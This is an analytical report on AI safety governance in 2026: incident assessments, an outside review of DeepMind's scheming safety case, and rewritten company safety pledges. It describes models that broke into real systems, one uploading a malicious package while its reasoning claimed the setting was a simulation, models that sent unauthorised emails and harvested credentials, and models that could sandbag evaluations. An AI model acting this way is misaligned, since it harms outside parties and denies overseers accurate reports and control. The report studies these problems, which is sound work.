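Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

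The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report on that model in February, and METR reviewed the report in March. Anthropic had not yet found the incident, so both assessed the model without one of the most important pieces of evidence about its behavior, even though METR had access to the unredacted report.

Anthropic had noticed milder signs of the same problem. NDTV reported that, according to the February report, Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively collected login credentials during internal use. The company did not know that the model had already gone too far in someone else's systems while trying to finish a task.

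The incidents do not refute the main conclusion of the reports, which concerns catastrophes. None of the four caused one, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they were doing. They do weaken the claim that the company would notice serious misbehaviour and respond in time. It took about seven months to find the January incident, and its first search missed it. (Anthropic might respond faster to problems in its normal internal use, which it monitors in other ways.)

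In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The model repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. But it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found its actions consistent with knowing this. When researchers changed the transcript to make the real-world setting clearer, the model still attacked.

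This is a problem for the August argument, because Anthropic relies on the chain of thought to find misalignment. A reviewer who read only the model's statements about a simulation might have concluded that the model was making an honest mistake, which Anthropic would not count as misalignment. The incident shows that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it acts, though one incident doesn't show that models routinely hide what they know.

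Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the first disclosures by raising its misalignment rating in the August report. Anthropic published its detailed assessment of the Mythos 5 incident only in September, along with the fourth incident. In that month's system card for Mythos 5.1, it kept the rating at "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

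In a letter published by his office, US Representative Greg Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The September search found no further cases as serious as the four, which partly answered his first question. The search did not cover a separate incident during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet assessed when it published the August rating.

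## How did Google DeepMind's published safety case fare under outside review?

Google DeepMind's researchers have published one safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., May 2025), they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to cause severe harm in this way. Outside reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found it too vague and too thinly supported to justify deploying a model. Google's framework did not call for the case, since the model had reached no Critical Capability Level.

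### The argument

The case has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

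Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats behind the first premise: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Phuong and colleagues support the claim about stealth by comparing models with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to do the same.

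This approach has a big advantage because Google doesn't have to show that the model is aligned, which is much harder than showing that it lacks an ability. But Google would have little other evidence of safety if the model turned out to be more capable than it seemed. The Future of Life Institute noted that the tests cover what models can do, not what they tend to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a red-teaming system ran the tests.

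For the second premise, Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of each.

Because the model needs both abilities, Google can be wrong about one and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the tests have missed dangerous stealth and a 20% chance that they have missed situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is only 2%. But if a single cause could spoil both sets of tests, the chance could be as high as 10%. One such cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

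### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They worked almost entirely from public documents, whereas METR had seen unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. Google clarified the top claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft.

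The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

Much of the reviewers' work was finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. In the bioweapons example, the possibility that real attackers are more skilled than the red team would be a defeater for the claim that the safeguards are strong enough. The company could answer it with better evidence or by narrowing the claim. It could also accept the remaining doubt, but then it should estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

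Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already raised. To Google's credit, its researchers published many objections to their own argument. However, they said only that the case should hold in the near future and did not estimate the risk that these doubts leave.

Some of the complaints are less serious than the gaps in the case's definitions, which would be a problem in any format. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop, and they marked the case down for departing from its format. A safety case can be convincing without following that format.

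### Severe harm to whom, from what, and until when?

Phuong and colleagues do not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google describes it as harm from incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers could not test a claim with no threshold, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

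The paper is just as unclear about which system the safety case covers. The top claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y", but the paper does not specify whether X includes the tools, memory and other software that turn a language model into a working agent. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a system, with eleven components, and they say Google's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.

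Deployment Y is some kind of internal use, but the paper doesn't specify which teams would use the model, what for, or who would check its work. It might mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. A model that helps a few researchers tidy their code can do much less damage than one that can change software on billions of devices.

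Phuong and colleagues give their case a rough period of validity, extending it to "immediate successors" within four months, but they don't tie this limit to any measurable change in the model. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google is trying to improve planning and awareness of context because these make its products more useful. Google is therefore working to create some of the abilities that Phuong and colleagues say are missing, and it needs to specify what test result would mean the case no longer holds.

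If the four months began when the paper appeared in May 2025, they ended in September. Google repeated the tests for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, and reported in November that the model had passed three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to qualify.

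### Did Google use the case to decide on a release?

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case influenced Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited the case in the model card, which suggests that it did, but Google had first launched the model in late March, before the safety case paper came out.

When Google later used the argument for Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote in its report that it attached no explicit rule for accepting risk to these tests, so a bad result would not automatically have blocked the release.

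Yet Google did rely on the argument in the same report, which explains why it considered a model acceptable to deploy. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness, which is the same reasoning as in the 2025 safety case. Google's later use of the argument makes it fair to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision, as the reviewers did, even though it was a research paper.

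### Are accidents fair counter-examples?

The comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

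Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The people involved had access to a system in which one change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks failed to catch the mistake.

Knight Capital's loss is well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example by their definition. Google could reject CrowdStrike too, because a costly computer outage may not qualify if severe harm means significant harm to humanity. The dispute is hard to settle while Google leaves "severe harm" undefined.

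A more basic objection is that Phuong and colleagues were writing about covert intent. Companies make so many software changes that a few go badly wrong by chance, but a saboteur has to find a change that will do great damage and also pass the checks, which takes considerable knowledge of the system. The accidents therefore do little to undermine the claim that a scheming model needs situational awareness. Both failures also became obvious quickly, so they are weak evidence about a model that wants to sabotage safety research unnoticed for months.

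Even so, the accidents are fair counter-examples to the claim as worded, which does not mention intent. They also show that a single harmful act may need little stealth. If the usual checks miss a faulty update that an engineer submitted by mistake, they would probably miss the same update from someone who knew it was faulty, and it would later look like an honest error. So the accidents count against the premise that severe harm always requires exceptional stealth, but not against a narrower premise about long covert campaigns.

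A better example appears only briefly, in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed huge unauthorised bets. He deceived the people who were supposed to check his work, though he was not trying to ruin the bank. A defender of Google's case could still reply that he was unusually good at deception.

The reviewers' more direct objection to the first premise is that a deployment can supply part of both abilities. A model doesn't have to work out its circumstances if its instructions, its memory or a leaked document describes them. It also may not need to be skilled at deception if it can reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each look harmless to the monitoring system.

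Models are also harder to oversee than employees in some ways. They work faster, they can produce more code than people can read, and many copies may share the same flaw. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in even though the model apparently hid nothing, which suggests a model can escape notice without much stealth.

### How much do the tests show?

For each result, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely it would be if Google's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks dangerous stealth and situational awareness in real use.

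One reason is that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check much the same thing, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they think two meaningfully support Google's claim and two give weak evidence against it, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

Sandbagging is a deeper problem. A model with good situational awareness might recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose, so a low score is most misleading for the models Google should worry about. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. Google has since given it some attention in its report on Gemini 4 Argon.

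Even if a model isn't deliberately underperforming, failing a test proves less than it seems to. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test. A model with a 6% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). According to the reviewers, engineers typically have to show that a system that could cause severe harm has a probability of failure of around one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, with the usual 95% confidence, Google would need about three billion trials without such a failure.

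No AI developer could meet that standard with tests like these. The reviewers conclude that developers also need other kinds of evidence, including evidence about the company, such as whether it controls changes to a model after testing and whether anyone independent checks that the tests work properly.

### What reviewers need from a developer

The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google presumably had or should have had. They recommend that developers provide such information from the start.

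| What the developer should provide | Why reviewers need it | What Google's paper provided |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | A release needs stronger evidence than a research project | No clear statement |
| A precise top claim | They cannot test a claim about undefined harm | No definition of severe harm |
| A description of the system, its users, its permissions and its oversight | The same model may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another | An unspecified internal deployment |
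| An analysis of how harm could occur and how much risk remains | They can compare it with their own and look for gaps | Three informal threat models and no estimate of risk |
| Full details of the tests, including how the developer chose the pass marks | They have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing | Detailed, open-source tests, but some arbitrary pass marks |
| Conditions that would end the case's validity | Models and their uses change quickly | Immediate successors within four months |

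Ideally, trusted reviewers would also run the tests themselves, read records of what the model did, and watch the monitoring systems at work. If a developer can't allow this, Barrett and colleagues want it to share at least sample records, near misses, and evidence that it used the controls it describes. If it has to keep evidence secret, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

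They also think the company, not named employees, should be the author of any safety case that supports a deployment, because the company takes responsibility for the decision and because criticism is easier to give and receive when it is not about a colleague's work.

These are reasonable requests, but a review like this one may be too slow to keep up with new models. Google published its reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months apart, so a three-month review of the first model would have ended about when the second came out. More staff and better access would help. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks building substitutes.

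The published review mentions no comments from Google on the draft. Google DeepMind did move its stealth threshold into the category that needs no safety case, but it published that change six days before the review's date.

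## What happens when a promise becomes costly to keep?

When a safety promise becomes costly to keep, AI companies usually reinterpret or rewrite it. They seldom break one outright, partly because few of their promises are precise enough to break. The clearest breach is xAI's release of a model that scored well above the company's limit for dishonesty. The most disputed change is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Companies have also held back models and training runs when doing so was costly, but often no promise clearly required them to.

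### What companies may do if their rivals are careless

A company that delays a model for safety may lose business to rivals that don't. If the rivals' models are just as dangerous, the delay may not make the public much safer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic allow for this problem in their policies.

OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind has no such clause, but it considers rivals' models whenever it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar public models have few safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to make the same kind of argument about marginal risk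 in a Risk Report.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company establish? | The risks really have changed, and relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | The residual risk is acceptable | The absolute risk and, if industry-wide risk is high, how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' |
| Must it tell the public? | Yes | No | Yes, in the Risk Report, with possible redactions |
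| Who must approve? | No special approval mentioned | The internal body that approves every such release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |
| How much protection must remain? | More than the rival has | No fixed minimum | At least its present protections against known chemical and biological weapons |

OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, but if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet that requirement. Anthropic has the strictest approval rule, but the Risk Report that its board and the Trust approve can come out after the release. Google commits to the least, since it need not disclose that a rival's weak safeguards influenced its decision.

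Google also considers rivals' security when deciding how well to protect its models' weights. It may accept less security than it recommends if that level matches how other developers protect similar models. It argues that its recommendations would do society little good unless the whole field followed them. For automated research and misalignment, however, Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors it considers when deciding whether to deploy a model. This is sensible, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for Google to put its own model in charge of important systems.

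The bioweapons example shows what can go wrong with arguments from marginal risk. Suppose two companies each offer an assistant that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. With 50 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, either assistant on its own would add 25 expected deaths a year:

50 × 10,000 × (6 − 1) / 100,000 = 25

That is over the limit of 20. But each company can point out that novices could use the other's assistant instead. Compared with a world that already has the other assistant, its own adds nothing:

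50 × 10,000 × (6 − 6) / 100,000 = 0

Both companies conclude that their assistants are safe enough, and the expected number of deaths still rises by 25 a year.

Google avoids part of this problem by comparing misuse risks with a world without generative AI when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI does much the same for biological and chemical weapons, using a 2021 baseline. Rivals can then affect only the later decision about safeguards. Anthropic must report the absolute risk, so in this example its readers would at least see the figure of 25 deaths.

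### Anthropic's promises about competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic also promises to do more in certain competitive situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will imminently have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
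- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. It will delay as needed.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something similar at the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

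The first two promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The appendix would not require Anthropic to delay in that case. Even if every competitor were careful, Anthropic might not have strong evidence of it, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The promises therefore offer little protection in a close race, though the third could still help good safeguards spread from one company to another.

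### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's main public reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

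Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, has given fuller reasons for it. People at Anthropic expected the old policy's next thresholds to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to build such defences in that time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

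He also thinks the pledge made it harder for Anthropic to judge its models honestly. Because an unfavourable finding could stop work, he said there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result.

The evidence often did not show whether a risk was high or low. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had paused then, it would have struggled to persuade anyone else to stop. Karnofsky expects that pausing alone would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

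He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that he could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

### The case against the change

Critics charge that Anthropic withdrew a binding promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. GovAI notes that Anthropic dropped the lower threshold for automated research and the affirmative case that went with it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold.

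Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it was not a sudden response to one model. But he wanted it partly because the next requirements looked unreachable, which supports the critics' account of why Anthropic dropped the promise.

Some critics say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as tying the company to the mast, and that people had chosen careers because of it. They argue that a company has not really committed to anything if it can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He adds that the rewrite was long and difficult, so the company could hardly change the policy at will.

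Another objection is that if Anthropic moves as fast as its least careful rival to stay in the race, it is hard to see why the public should prefer that Anthropic win. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic can still reduce risk in ways that don't slow it down much, and that other companies or regulators are more likely to copy those measures.

Critics also question his claim that no regulation is close to requiring companies to pause. One pointed out that signatories to the EU's code of practice already agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is a fair point, although each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk.

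Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had already predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund large training runs would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would come under pressure to put profit first.

### How binding was the old pledge?

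The dispute is partly about an escape clause in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy opened with a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, and that sentence contained no exception for competition. According to GovAI, the 2023 version of the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then argue for regulation to the US government.

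So the pledge was always conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was firmer. GovAI faults the company for not correcting this impression. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had sounded less like a set of unilateral commitments. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested that early commitments of this kind could include escape clauses.

The footnote also discusses the option of keeping the pledge and using the exception when necessary. GovAI thinks this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI also rejects keeping the pledge and pausing, because Anthropic would fall behind and, in the company's view, lose its ability to do safety research. It prefers the remaining option, which is to drop the pledge openly and add other measures.

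### GovAI and the Future of Life Institute disagree

GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3 but became more positive after studying it more closely. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and it valued the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, especially the information about internal models. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company won't keep.

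GovAI still objected that, without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It argued that a pause would also have warned the world far more effectively than a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead. Other companies, it added, might copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. GovAI said that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

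The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Its July 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and its reviewers argued that such a promise must be a red line that doesn't depend on what competitors do. The institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three wanted other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

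GovAI is more convincing about the old pledge, because a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep gives the public false comfort. But the institute has the better argument about the result, which is that the leading companies are all waiting for one another. People probably wouldn't trust the old pledge if Anthropic restored it, since the company could withdraw it again. A pledge that the board couldn't change without the Trust's consent would be worth more.

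Events since February give some support to Karnofsky's hope that Anthropic would assess risk more candidly once a bad finding no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, and in November it told investors in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to resist the second conclusion. But misleading investors is also risky, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the disclosure.

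### xAI's limit on dishonesty

According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

xAI explained that the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply. This is a weak excuse. The limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher points out that this danger is arguably greater in models that carry out tasks by themselves. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

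xAI's framework was six months late. The company had promised one by February 2025 under the Seoul commitments, but the draft it published that month was mostly placeholders.

Outsiders could catch xAI only because it had published a number for acceptable risk. Its June 2026 framework gives none, so a similar release today might not clearly break any rule. Companies have good reason to avoid precise promises unless someone also penalises vague ones.

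### Disputed releases at OpenAI and Google

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model rated High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

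In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's excuse has a little outside support. When the framework came out in April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered these safeguards, so at least one careful reader was unsure even then. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading it could not confidently show that the model fell outside the rule. A company that treated its framework as a safety case would have to treat that doubt as a reason for more protection.

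Google's case, from the same month, was about whether a model counted as new. On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time required a new assessment when an update brought meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance.

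The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, people used that model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of the old one.

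That inference is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. The complaint about publication is stronger, especially because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card the year before. Two months later, in version 3.1, Google narrowed its rule on updated models. There is no evidence that the Deep Think dispute prompted this change, but the narrower rule would make a similar release easier to defend.

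### Lapses that Anthropic admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses.

| What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The delay let staff draw out more of the model's abilities | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, arguably without a required policy update | The new tasks were a better test, and the rule was ambiguous | Clarified the rule |
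| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering | It had disclosed this internally and thought it unlikely to have badly underestimated the model | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in the policy | Existing methods could not predict such a margin with confidence | Replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

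Anthropic said that none of these posed more than minimal risk, which is believable for a three-day delay. The third lapse is more worrying, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities makes an inability case look stronger than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but in three of the four cases it responded by relaxing or rewording the rule.

Anthropic changed other rules before it could breach them. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next level of safeguards by the time it built models that needed the current level. It explained that thresholds do not fall into such neat groups.

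On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to put into effect. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. Anthropic argued that widespread misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that Anthropic never had to meet the stricter version.

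### When did a promise hold something back?

Karnofsky gives the best evidence that a promise changed what a company did, though he is an insider who helped carry out the promise. Anthropic had committed to making its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. To do that, it had to build filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners to run the same filters on their own platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without the policy, because too many departments had other priorities.

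He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. Anthropic also later found an eleven-month gap in the protection, in its contractors' conversations. But the promise had a useful side effect. When staff proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published report.

OpenAI came closest to honouring a promise to halt. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development once a model is Critical, and it had just said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. But it paused before formally giving Astra that rating, and only weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it might well have paused without the promise. The same doubt applies to its September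 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since no rule in the framework clearly required that decision.

Anthropic has also held models back when no rule required it. The Future of Life Institute describes how, in spring 2026, the company restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Yet Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. On 30 November, nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without promising it in advance. But because the pause doesn't rest on a published condition, outsiders can't tell from the policy what would justify ending it.

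## Should companies have to win approval of a safety case before going further?

In late 2026, AI developers and their critics debated a rule that would bar a developer from training or releasing a more capable model until independent reviewers accepted its safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a common version. Before deploying a model, a company must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns.

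The rule would require companies to get external reviewers' approval before going further, which no company has promised to do. The company in the bioweapons example would have to send reviewers its claim that the assistant adds no more than 20 deaths a year, along with the red team's results. If the reviewers thought the red team was too weak, the company would have to hire a better one and stop work on the assistant's successor in the meantime.

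### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", a more cautious request than a slowdown.

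In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

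Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leading company could benefit if everyone slowed down together. That is a reason to keep companies from choosing the reviewers and writing the rules, but it isn't an argument against requiring outside approval.

The two companies had already disagreed about how much power outsiders should have. In June, Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests under Amodei's proposal, whereas the evaluator in a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier could not block anything. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the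 Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's November principles for legislation under headings that include risk assessments, audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published the company's newest proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (quoted by Downes, 2026). The limits could rise as people become more confident in safety and more capable themselves.

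The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start, because good results on alignment tests prove little if the model can hide what it is doing.

To judge when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. OpenAI reports its logarithm, called the loss:

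loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the correct fragment, averaged over the test as a geometric mean. The values of p below assume that the loss uses the usual natural logarithm. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a p of about 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, or a p of about 47%.

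Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December that if developers limited only pretraining, they would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

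The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Each developer tests its models on its own private code, and different models divide text into fragments of different lengths. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.8 per fragment, but the fragments average four characters for the first model and 3.2 for the second. Their losses per character are 0.8 / 4 = 0.20 and 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25, so the first model is better. An outside body could largely solve this by testing every model on the same hidden text and measuring the loss per character.

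Perplexity may still be useful as one of several triggers. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric to build limits around. One of her colleagues prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

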